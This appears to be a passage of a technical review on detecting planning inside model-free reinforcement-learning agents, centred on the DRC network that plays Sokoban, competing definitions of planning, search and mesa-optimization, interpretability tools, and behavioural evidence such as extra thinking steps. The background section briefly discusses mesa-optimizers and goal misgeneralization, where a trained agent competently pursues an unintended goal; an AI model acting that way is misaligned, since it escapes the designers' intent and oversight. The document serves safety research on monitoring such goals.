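# Mechanistic interpretability of reinforcement-learning agents: detecting planning in trained policies

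## Background: trained policies and the tools for looking inside them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In most current work, training adjusts a neural network that picks the agent's actions. The designers choose the reward and the training procedure, but they do not choose how the finished network does this, and they usually do not know. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or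 to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

Most mechanistic interpretability work concerns language and image models. In early 2023 Neel Nanda, a specialist in language models, listed open problems about agents. One near the top was how far agents model their environment and how far they are just a large collection of learned heuristics. A heuristic is, roughly, a rule that picks an action directly from how the current situation looks. An agent that plans first works out some of its later moves and uses them to choose the current one. Agents of the two kinds can behave alike for a long time, especially on problems similar to those in training.

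Safety researchers care whether a policy plans or relies on heuristics because the two should behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Heuristics tend to fail clumsily there, while a planner may stay competent and find an unexpected route to whatever goal it acquired in training, which may not be the one its designers intended. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, connect their work to two such concerns. One is the "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that itself pursues an objective through internal reasoning. The other is goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They hope that researchers who can read a goal directly from a network can also monitor and correct it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*,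 note that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that whether they internally optimize a goal is unresolved. Much of the detailed evidence comes from far smaller networks that play puzzles and board games.

### Reinforcement learning in a grid world

One task in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) illustrates most of the basic terms. An agent and a goal are placed on random empty squares of a 32 by 32 grid scattered with obstacles. The *state* is the whole arrangement at a given moment. An *action* moves the agent. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on an obstacle, either of which ends the episode, and −0.01 for every other step. The *policy* maps what the agent observes to the actions it takes. Here it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action.

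What training tries to increase is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. If $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1, the return and the *value function* of a policy $\pi$ are

$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'}, \qquad v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right].$$

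The value of a state is thus the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps following $\pi$. (If the agent cannot observe the full state, the history of its observations replaces $s$.) With $\gamma = 0.97$, the figure Guez and colleagues used, an agent that will reach the goal on its third move has a return of −0.01 − 0.0097 + 0.9409, or about 0.92. If the goal is ten moves away, the return is about 0.68. Values computed this way increase towards the goal, and an agent with accurate values for the best possible policy would need to look only one move ahead to act perfectly.

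However, there are too many possible layouts for a network to store a value for each. Guez and colleagues argue that a simple learned function will have difficulty predicting accurately across so many combinations, whereas a planning algorithm can compute the answer for the current layout. Training may therefore favour planning, if the network is able to do it.

The agents in question learn by an *actor-critic* method. The network has two outputs, the policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value (the critic). After a stretch of play, training compares the return $g_t$ that followed an action $a_t$ with the critic's estimate $v_\theta(s_t)$ and shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ along

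$$\bigl(g_t - v_\theta(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

so that an action becomes more probable if things went better than the critic estimated and less probable if they went worse; the critic meanwhile moves towards the returns that actually occurred. The update has no term for predicting the next state.

### Agents with and without a model

Some agents are built to plan. *Model-based* reinforcement learning builds a model of the environment and then plans with it. The main part of that model is a *transition model*, meaning anything that encodes which state follows from a given state and action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known example, MuZero, which learns three functions. The first turns past observations into an internal state. The second, the dynamics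 function, takes an internal state and a hypothetical action and returns the next internal state and the expected reward. The third takes an internal state and returns a policy and a value. At every move, Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to try out imagined sequences of actions, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari video games, exploring the more promising ones more often. It then chooses an action with a probability that depends on how often the search went through it. Because the search is ordinary program code wrapped around the network, we can establish that MuZero plans without using interpretability.

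A *model-free* agent lacks any such component. Its network maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it by reward alone. But "model-free" describes how the agent was built and trained, not what its weights compute. Guez and colleagues tested whether model-free training might produce an approximate planning algorithm that no one had built in, given a large and flexible enough network. MuZero shows a hint of something similar. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search in Atari to a single simulation, so that the network's raw policy picked the move, it still played well. They suggest that the policy had by then internalised the benefits of search. The network may do some searching of its own in a single pass, or it may equally have memorised the sort of move that search tends to recommend, and we can't tell which from its score.

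### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s, has become the standard testing ground. The player moves around a warehouse and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free, but the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, because moving it would require standing inside a wall, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. One careless push early in a level can make it unsolvable, though the game may continue for another hundred moves before time runs out.

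Sokoban is also hard in the complexity-theory sense. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can decide whether a level has a solution using memory that grows only polynomially with the level's size, and that every other problem with this property can be translated efficiently into a Sokoban level. The theorem is about levels of unlimited size, but the boards in these experiments are small. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used A\*, a classical search algorithm, to find the shortest solution to each one, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on one processor.

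Those boards come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by program and released. Every level is 10 by 10 squares with walls around the edge, so that play takes place on 8 by 8, and has four boxes and four targets. There are three grades of difficulty:

| Set | Levels | How Guez and colleagues selected them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for testing | Straight from the level generator |
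| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for testing | Levels that a small trained network, with its memory wiped at every step, failed in ten attempts |
| Hard | 3,332 | Medium-type levels that a larger trained network failed in ten attempts |

"Hard" here means hard for an earlier network of the same family, which doesn't necessarily mean the level needs a long solution. The grades overlap somewhat because the unfiltered set can include difficult levels.

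The reward in the 2024 experiments is −0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and 10 for completing the level. (Guez and colleagues give the step penalty as −0.01.) The median solution of an unfiltered training level takes 30 steps, so an agent that solves a level in 30 steps without taking any box off a target collects 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points before discounting. Wasting a few steps therefore loses much less reward than making the level unsolvable.

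### The DRC(3,3) network

This research centres on the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues designed without any planning machinery. A DRC($D$,$N$) has $D$ recurrent layers that run $N$ times for each move in the game. DRC(3,3) did best in nearly all of their tests, and later researchers mostly used it too.

A picture of the board enters first, one pixel per square in the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. An *encoder* of two convolutional layers processes it. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over every position of its input, so whatever it computes for one square it computes for all of them. The encoder's output then goes to three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", is a recurrent network: it carries activations forward from one step to the next and uses learned multipliers, called gates, to regulate what it keeps.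 In a ConvLSTM the gates come from convolutions, here with filters of 3 by 3 squares. Each layer holds a cell state $c$ and an output $h$, and updates them by

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies number by number. The gate $f$ scales down the old cell state, $i$ and $j$ together determine what the layer adds to it, and $o$ scales what the layer passes on. All four depend on the encoded picture, on the output of the layer below and on the layer's own previous output.

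One pass through the three layers is a *tick*. The network runs three ticks before every move, using the same weights each time, so it performs nine layers of computation in sequence. At the start of each new tick, the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer. A 3 by 3 filter moves information only one square each time it is applied, so the designers added a shortcut that computes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds them to every square at the next tick. After the third tick, a fully connected network with 256 hidden units converts the top layer's output into the policy and the critic's value estimate.

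Each layer's hidden state consists of 32 *channels* for $h$ and 32 for $c$, and each channel is a 10 by 10 grid, like the board. Each square of the puzzle therefore has 192 numbers across the three layers. Researchers can draw a channel as a heat map over the level, which makes the DRC unusually convenient to study. However, in the 2025 paper Taufeeque and colleagues found that the trained network's channels sit a square or two off their true position, and shifted them back before drawing them.

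The whole network has 1,285,125 parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the fully connected part at the end. Guez and colleagues printed a figure of about 2 million, but according to the 2024 paper, they have since confirmed that their network is comparable in size and that some of their printed counts were typographical errors. After two billion steps of training on unfiltered levels, the 2024 network solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a second DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps and gave it an 8 by 8 symbolic description of the board instead of a picture. Although the two networks share a design, results for one may not hold for the other.

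### Tools for looking inside

Some of the standard tools only read a network's activations, which can show that the activations correlate with something outside the network. Others change the activations and record the effect on the output. Only these tools can show that the network's behaviour depends on the activations.

A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations. Bush and colleagues give the example of the number of targets still empty on a Sokoban board. To train this probe, a researcher runs the agent on many boards, stores the activations $g$, labels each board with its count, and fits a vector $w_k$ for each possible count $k$. The probe then predicts the count with the highest score $w_k \cdot g$. If it does well on new boards, the activations contain the count in an easily readable form. *Post-Hoc Approaches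 to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, explains that the probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the count, which might be a by-product of detecting targets and have no effect on any move.

*Ablation* tests how much a network depends on a component by setting the component's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, so that they carry no information about the current input. Taufeeque and colleagues ablated parts of the DRC's update rule in their 2025 paper. Fixing the forget gate $f$ at its average on the first tick of each move reduced performance by 2.66%, while doing the same to the output $h$ left the network unable to solve a single level. Ablation provides causal evidence, but the results can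 be misleading. A component the network uses may look dispensable because a backup replaces it, and total collapse may only show that the network fails on activations unlike any it produced in training.

*Activation patching* is more selective. It copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with a language model and the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activations from the Italian run into the French run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. For a Sokoban agent, a suitable pair might be two boards that differ only in the position of one target.

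Researchers can also *steer* a network by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. Suppose a probe finds a direction $p$ that correlates with "this box will move up". If the network uses $p$ to represent that move, then the edit $h' = h + \alpha p$ on the box's square, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, should make the agent push the box up. Steering therefore tests whether the probe's direction has a causal effect on the agent's behavior. In the 2024 experiments, a small $\alpha$ often failed to produce the intended move, and a large one could make the agent act randomly.

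Patching and steering can both change a network's output by a route that the network never used before the edit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the edited direction combines two parts. The first part correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, and the second affects the output but is normally dormant. The patch passes a signal from the first to the second, which changes the answer. A successful edit is therefore not enough to show that the network ordinarily works that way. That takes more evidence, such as edited activations that look like naturally occurring ones, or other interventions along the supposed pathway that have the predicted effects.

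All these methods need a researcher to say where or what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for candidates by itself. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat h = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

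$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty $\Omega$ on using many items at once. With luck each item, or feature, responds to one recognisable thing. In a language model, Sharkey and colleagues report, one such feature tracked whether a sentence was acceptable English more accurately than the official labels of the dataset.

Like a probe's direction, a feature found this way is only correlational until someone intervenes on it. The intervention needs care because the reconstruction is never exact. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which replacing real activations with those rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features made the model about as good at predicting text as one trained with a tenth of the computation. If a researcher edits a feature and inserts the rebuilt activations, some of the change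 in behaviour will come from this reconstruction error. To avoid this, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a method that adds to the original activations only the difference the edit makes, $h' = h + D(z' - z)$, and so leaves everything the dictionary failed to capture unchanged.

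## What counts as a plan, look-ahead and search

Probes and interventions can show that a network holds certain information and that its behaviour depends on it. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition, and researchers who study trained policies use "plan", "look-ahead" and "search" in several senses. A maze small enough to solve by eye helps show how those senses differ.

### Three policies in one maze

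In the drawing below, A is the agent, G is the goal and # is a wall. The agent moves one square up, down, left or right and can't leave the grid.

```
Training maze          One wall moved

.  .  .  .  .          .  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .          .  #  #  .  .
A  .  .  .  G          A  .  .  #  G
```

From its starting square the agent can go right, along a corridor that reaches the goal in four moves, or up, along a detour of eight. Suppose that the training set consists of the left-hand maze with its rotations and mirror images, eight mazes in all, and that training could have produced any of these policies:

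- A *lookup table* stores one action for each picture of a maze with the agent in it. The agent acts from four squares in each of the eight mazes, so the table has 32 entries.
- A *straight-line rule* moves the agent to whichever open neighbouring square is closest to the goal as the crow flies.
- A *planner* traces the possible routes from the agent's square, counts the moves in each, and takes the first step of the shortest.

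In every training maze, all three send the agent straight down the corridor. Their actions and rewards are the same, so nothing in the training record distinguishes them.

In the right-hand maze, one wall has moved down a square and now blocks the corridor just before the goal. The planner takes the agent up and around to the goal in eight moves. The straight-line rule sends the agent right until it reaches the dead end. The only open neighbour there is the square behind it, so the agent steps back, then forward again, and repeats this forever. The lookup table has no entry for the new picture, so the agent's behaviour depends on the table's default. If the default is to use the most similar stored picture, the agent walks along the corridor and keeps pushing against the wall.

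One altered maze is weak evidence, though, because an agent following a rule such as "enter the corridor unless there is a wall in it" would also move up first, without tracing any route.

The policies should be easier to tell apart by their internals, but a probe alone might not be enough. A probe trained on the eight training mazes to predict the agent's next three moves from the lookup table's activations could succeed perfectly, because the maze's identity determines the route. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make the same point about language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though the task requires no planning.

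Activation patching is more informative. A researcher could run a network on both mazes, then take the activations that represent the far end of the corridor in the altered maze and copy them into the run on the training maze. In the planner, this should switch the first move from right to up, because the network now represents the corridor as blocked. With the straight-line rule, it should change nothing, because the first move depends only on the goal's position and the squares next to the agent. In the lookup table, the patch might prevent the network from matching the maze to a stored entry, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the detour.

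### The working definitions

Bush and colleagues call a plan a sequence of potential future actions. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They adapted the usual definition in reinforcement learning by dropping its requirement that the agent consult an explicit world model, so any way of predicting consequences counts. Their definition covers only planning at the moment of decision. An agent doesn't qualify through background planning alone, the field's term for using a world model during training to improve the policy.

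In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues separate having a plan from the process that produced it. Their plan is simply the sequence of the agent's future actions. Every agent has one in that sense, so the weight falls on a further notion, the *causally represented* plan. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state at time $t$, $s_k$ a hypothetical later state of the environment, $a_k$ the action the agent takes there, and $m$ a simple model such as a logistic regression. The network causally represents its plan if two conditions hold:

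$$\text{Prediction:}\quad a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)\ \text{ on average, for } k > t.$$

$$\text{Causality:}\quad \text{changing } z_t \text{ to } z_t' \text{ changes the actions so that } a_k' \approx m(z_t', s_k).$$

Since $m$ also receives the later state, the plan need not be a timed list of actions. It can be a map with an arrow on each square, and the later state determines which arrow applies. Bush and colleagues use maps of this kind, although their definition mentions sequences. When they tried to read a timed list from their Sokoban agent (for example, "the action in four steps"), the probes did only slightly better than probes that received the board itself.

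Neither condition requires the network to have evaluated anything. For example, a table could store a complete route for each maze, load the matching route into memory at the start and then follow it. A probe could read the route, and editing the memory would change the agent's later moves. The table would have a causally represented plan, but it would not be planning in Bush and colleagues' sense.

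For Taufeeque and colleagues, *search* means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The evaluation may be rough and rely on heuristics, but the network has to represent competing plans explicitly and choose among them. (They concluded, with low confidence, that their Sokoban network does not search.)

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They contrast look-ahead, which means reasoning about the moves one will make later, with heuristics based on the current position. A heuristic might favour a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, purely because of how the pieces are arranged. Look-ahead can follow a single line of play. They suggest that comparing several lines might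 be called search, which they did not test for. They claim only that the network looks ahead in particular positions.

Look-ahead and a causally represented plan differ in when the plan must affect the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent in a long corridor has stored "turn left at the end". If editing this memory changes the turn, the agent has a causally represented plan, even if it would have walked down the corridor the same way without the memory. Look-ahead requires the later move to affect the present choice.

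Recent definitions for language models include a similar requirement. Hanna and Ameisen require that an internal representation of a planned word cause the model both to produce that word later and to write a context that fits it. Both conditions hold if a model represents "accountant" before it reaches that word, and this makes it write "an" instead of "a". If it represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", the representation may well cause it to write "Austin" later, but it probably doesn't help produce the "is" in between, which is predictable without knowing the capital. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires a feature that encodes a later word, and suppressing that feature must change the next word.

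The broadest of these notions comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". Under its definition, a system is an *optimizer* if it internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The possibilities may be plans, but also single outputs, policies or strategies. A system's results don't determine whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization itself; its designer did that. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this definition very mechanistic and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative. On Dennett's view, roughly, it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its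 behavior.

Taken literally, this definition can count the straight-line rule as an optimizer. If the network computes the distance to the goal from each open neighbouring square and picks the smallest, it searches a space of at most four possibilities for the best score, though it never considers a second move. Yet the definition excludes control processes, as *Selection vs Control* points out. A thermostat, for example, steers a room towards a set temperature without choosing among possible courses of action. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that internal search gives enough structure to expect such an objective, but note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

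| Notion | Represents future actions | Evaluates | Considers alternatives | Must affect behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (Bush and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by predicted consequences | Not required | Yes |
| Causally represented plan (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | Not required | Not required | Yes, but a later action is enough |
| Look-ahead (Jenner and colleagues) | Yes | Not required | Not required | Yes, the present action |
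| Search (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes, in several plans | Yes, by predicted outcomes | Yes, explicitly | Yes |
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Not required | Yes, by an explicit objective | Yes | Not stated |

### Hard cases

A network could find its way through a maze without ever representing a route. It gives the goal the value 0 and then repeatedly updates all the other open squares at once by

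$$d(s) = 1 + \min_{s' \text{ next to } s} d(s'),$$

so that correct distances spread outwards from the goal by one square per round. In the altered maze the finished map is:

```
6  5  4  3  2
7  #  #  2  1
8  9  10 #  0
```

The agent compares the 7 above it with the 9 to its right and goes up. This is a form of dynamic programming, which engineers have deliberately built into networks such as the value iteration network, which Guez and colleagues tested against the DRC. The map handles the moved wall as well as any planner does, and each number on it is a prediction about the consequences of going that way. But it contains no sequence of actions, and you get one only by starting somewhere and following the numbers down. Someone who accepts arrows on squares as a plan should probably accept this too, since each number and its neighbours determine an arrow. It is harder to call this search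 in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, because the network stores only the best distance for each square and never represents two competing routes. Whether it is search under Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether finding the best route without going through the candidates counts as searching for it.

Some policies are trained to imitate the output of a search. Jenner and colleagues report that the version of Leela they studied learned from the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run. As with MuZero's raw policy, the training method doesn't settle whether such a network searches internally, and its classification under every definition above depends on whether it does. If the network only recognises positions in which search favours a certain move, it resembles the bottle cap, because the search took place earlier and in another system.

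A network that keeps a single plan and repairs it is a more contentious case. In the altered maze, it might start with "right, right, right, right", detect that the third move runs into a wall, erase that part and try alternatives until the whole route is clear. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition, because the network forms a plan and improves it by predicting consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues would not call it search, because the network never has more than one plan to select from. Yet Hubinger and colleagues explicitly count learning algorithms as optimizers, and the usual ones work the same way. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters to improve the score. By the same reasoning, a network that repairs one plan guided by an explicit objective is an optimizer.

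Repairing a plan is also hard to distinguish from comparing several in practice. A network that keeps each repair only when the new version scores better than the old has compared two plans, one after the other. The Sokoban network described in the 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues extends many path segments at once, and stronger segments suppress those they conflict with. This process could be described as either repair or comparison.

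Finally, a network may store a plan that never affects what it does. Suppose one part of a network runs the straight-line rule while another part, with no connection to the output, computes the shortest route. In the training mazes, this route matches the agent's actual moves, so a probe could use it to predict those moves perfectly. But erasing the route would not change the agent's behaviour, so the plan fails every test of influence on behaviour. Awkwardly, the network still meets the bare definition of an optimizer if the unused part finds its route by an internal search guided by an objective, because that definition doesn't require anything to use the result.

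The table below gives the verdicts, with the three maze policies for comparison. It assumes that the agent carries its internal state from one move to the next. Even a perfect planner would fail the causality condition if it started afresh at every move, because an edit made at one move could not affect its actions at later moves.

| Case | Plans (Bush and colleagues) | Causally represented plan (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Look-ahead (Jenner and colleagues) | Search (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) |
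|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with one action per picture | No | No | No | No | No |
| Straight-line rule | No | Only if it stores its later moves in advance | No | No | Yes, if it scores each neighbouring square |
| Planner that compares routes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distances spread in parallel | Yes, if a map counts as a plan | Yes, if the probe can compare neighbouring squares | Yes, if a map counts as future moves | No | Arguable |
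| Imitator of a search | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism |
| One plan, repaired | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if an explicit objective guides the repairs |
| Stored plan without effect | No | No | No | No | Only if an internal search produced it |

### Whether behaviour can settle the question

All these definitions concern what happens inside a network. The argument that researchers need to look there is as follows.

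1. A researcher who watches a policy records its actions on a finite number of inputs.
2. More than one algorithm would produce any such record.
3. Among the algorithms that fit the record, some plan and some do not.
4. The record therefore does not settle whether the policy plans.

The record of a policy's behavior is finite, and more than one algorithm can fit it. A large enough lookup table, for example, could reproduce whatever the policy did on the tested inputs. In the maze, the straight-line rule is a less artificial alternative that also fits.

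The claim that some of these algorithms plan and others don't is more open to dispute, because it assumes that planning is defined by mechanism. Guez and colleagues question whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to emulate a planning process almost perfectly. They prefer what they call a behaviourist approach, which treats planning as a property of how the agent interacts with its environment. On that view, an agent that behaves the right way is planning, whatever its mechanism. But the straight-line rule and the planner behave identically in the training mazes, so this definition can't distinguish them there, and someone who wants to predict what will happen when a wall moves needs that distinction.

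A more practical objection is that researchers don't have to exclude every conceivable algorithm. They have to exclude the plausible ones, and enough varied behaviour might do that. For lookup tables this works well. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, shows how to do it if one knows the size of the program. A program that computes a function stays the same length however many inputs one tests, while a table grows with each of them. Suppose a table has $M$ entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and the $i$-th distinct entry appears $n_i$ times. Even with the best possible compression of its entries, the table needs at least

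$$L = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{M}{n_i}$$

bits. If the program is shorter than that and still gives the right outputs, it isn't a lookup table.

In solving 900,000 training levels in about 30 moves each, the Sokoban network passes through about 27 million boards. If the four possible moves are equally common, a table of these boards and the network's moves would need at least 770 million bits. The network's 1.3 million parameters, at 32 bits each, total only 41 million bits, so it must be exploiting some regularity in the game.

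However, that regularity could be a heuristic. The bound excludes only tables that list every input with its output. A commenter on the post objected that real programs usually mix tables with computation, and that it matters much more *which* algorithm a program runs than whether it is a table. The straight-line rule would fit into a few lines of code, so it would pass any test of size.

To exclude heuristics, one can vary the task. Each new kind of maze eliminates the rules that fail in it, and the rules that survive have to take more and more of the maze's structure into account. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that gives this idea some force. They consider agents that receive a goal as an instruction, where a goal can be a chain of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such chains. The agent's probability of success must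 be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable, for every goal up to that length. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the policy alone then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$\bigl|\hat P - P\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Richens and colleagues estimate an environment's transition probabilities by offering the agent choices between two incompatible sub-goals. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal the probabilities. For an event that happens half the time and a flawless agent ($\delta = 0$) that can handle chains of 51 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. They also tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with low average error even though the agents failed completely at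 some goals.

So sufficiently varied behaviour does imply that the policy encodes a transition model, but only under demanding conditions that the Sokoban agents don't meet. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, whereas a push in Sokoban can be irreversible. It also assumes an agent that can pursue many different goals on request, and these agents learned only one task. The original proof covers only fully observed environments; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses partially observed ones. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, even an optimal policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

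They also state explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The method takes only the policy as input, so it recovers the same world model from any two agents that act alike, even if one compares complete routes before every move and the other spreads distances across a map.

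## Behaviour that suggests planning, and its limits as evidence

Mechanistic research on planning in model-free agents started from Guez and colleagues' claim that the DRC had learned an approximate planning algorithm. They based this claim on the performance of the DRC and several other networks, which they trained on Sokoban, navigation and other puzzle games. In their view, an agent that plans should generalize easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. The DRC met all three criteria, but an agent could meet each without planning.

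### Generalization and data efficiency

Guez and colleagues tested the networks' generalization on unfiltered Sokoban levels held out of training. Three of the competing networks had planning structure built in.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | None | 14% | 96% |
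| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Fully connected LSTM | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Arranges its computation as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Spreads values across a map | 12% | 56% |

The DRC also generalised to levels with more boxes than it was trained on. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four, compared with a 34% drop reported in the original I2A paper.

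Data efficiency here means learning from few different levels, though the agent can replay each one many times. When Guez and colleagues cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on test levels than on training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse.

These results, like the network's small size, are evidence against memorisation but do little to exclude heuristics. A good heuristic also generalises, and convolutional networks need fewer examples because they apply the same computation to every square. When Guez and colleagues trained the same two networks to imitate an expert, the larger one again generalised better, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the architecture. A high score is also a poor guide to how a network works. In the table, all three networks with built-in planning did worse than two convolutional networks without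 it.

Success on hard levels doesn't distinguish the DRC from a network without memory either. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), an early version of the 2024 paper on the Sokoban network, compared the DRC with a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. After training, the DRC solved 42.8% of the hard levels and the ResNet 26.2%. But throughout training, the relationship between success on the easier, unfiltered levels and success on the hard ones followed nearly the same curve for both networks, so a ResNet that matched a given DRC on the easier levels was about as good on the hard ones.

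### Extra thinking time

The third criterion led to the experiment that later researchers have used most. Guez and colleagues took trained networks and replaced up to the first ten actions with an action that does nothing. During these thinking steps the board stays the same, so the network gets no new information, but its recurrent layers update the hidden state for three more ticks per step. DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium levels this way, while a fully connected LSTM did not improve.

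Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50,000 medium levels. The success rate rose from 76.6% without thinking steps to 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, then levelled off or declined slightly as they tried up to 16. (Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) attribute the same gain to ten repetitions of the first observation, but the original measurements peaked at six. Ten was the maximum that Guez and colleagues tried.) The best number of steps varies a lot between levels, though. In a collection of levels made for human players, the network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, and solved another only with 128.

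The net gain combines improvements on some levels with losses on others. With six thinking steps, the network newly solved 6.9% of all levels, which is about three in ten of those it had failed before, and failed 2.2% of all levels after previously solving them. It also found faster solutions to 19% of all levels and slower ones to 5%.

In one of the newly solved levels, the agent without thinking time first pushes a box one square to the right. By the time it has dealt with a second box, a third can no longer reach its target. After thinking, it starts with the second box and completes the level. This seems typical of the newly solved levels, where the agent took longer to place each of the first three boxes than it had without thinking time, but placed the fourth sooner. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that without thinking time the agent is "impatient", starting with whichever boxes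 look easy and sometimes blocking the rest. Since every step reduces the reward, such haste may increase the average reward if most levels can still be solved despite it.

### Pacing

The agent has no action for standing still, but it can walk in circles. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a level in which it moves up and down several times before touching a box, then solves the puzzle. If it gets six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

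This is surprising because circling lowers the agent's return. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.97, a four-step circle adds 0.38 in penalties and reduces the value of all later rewards by 11%. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) analyses a formal model in which an agent can think instead of acting. Thinking earns no reward and counts as a step for discounting, so an optimal policy never thinks. But a network with limited computation, unlike an optimal policy, may not have found a good move by the time it must act, and a bad push can lose it the 10 points for completing the level.

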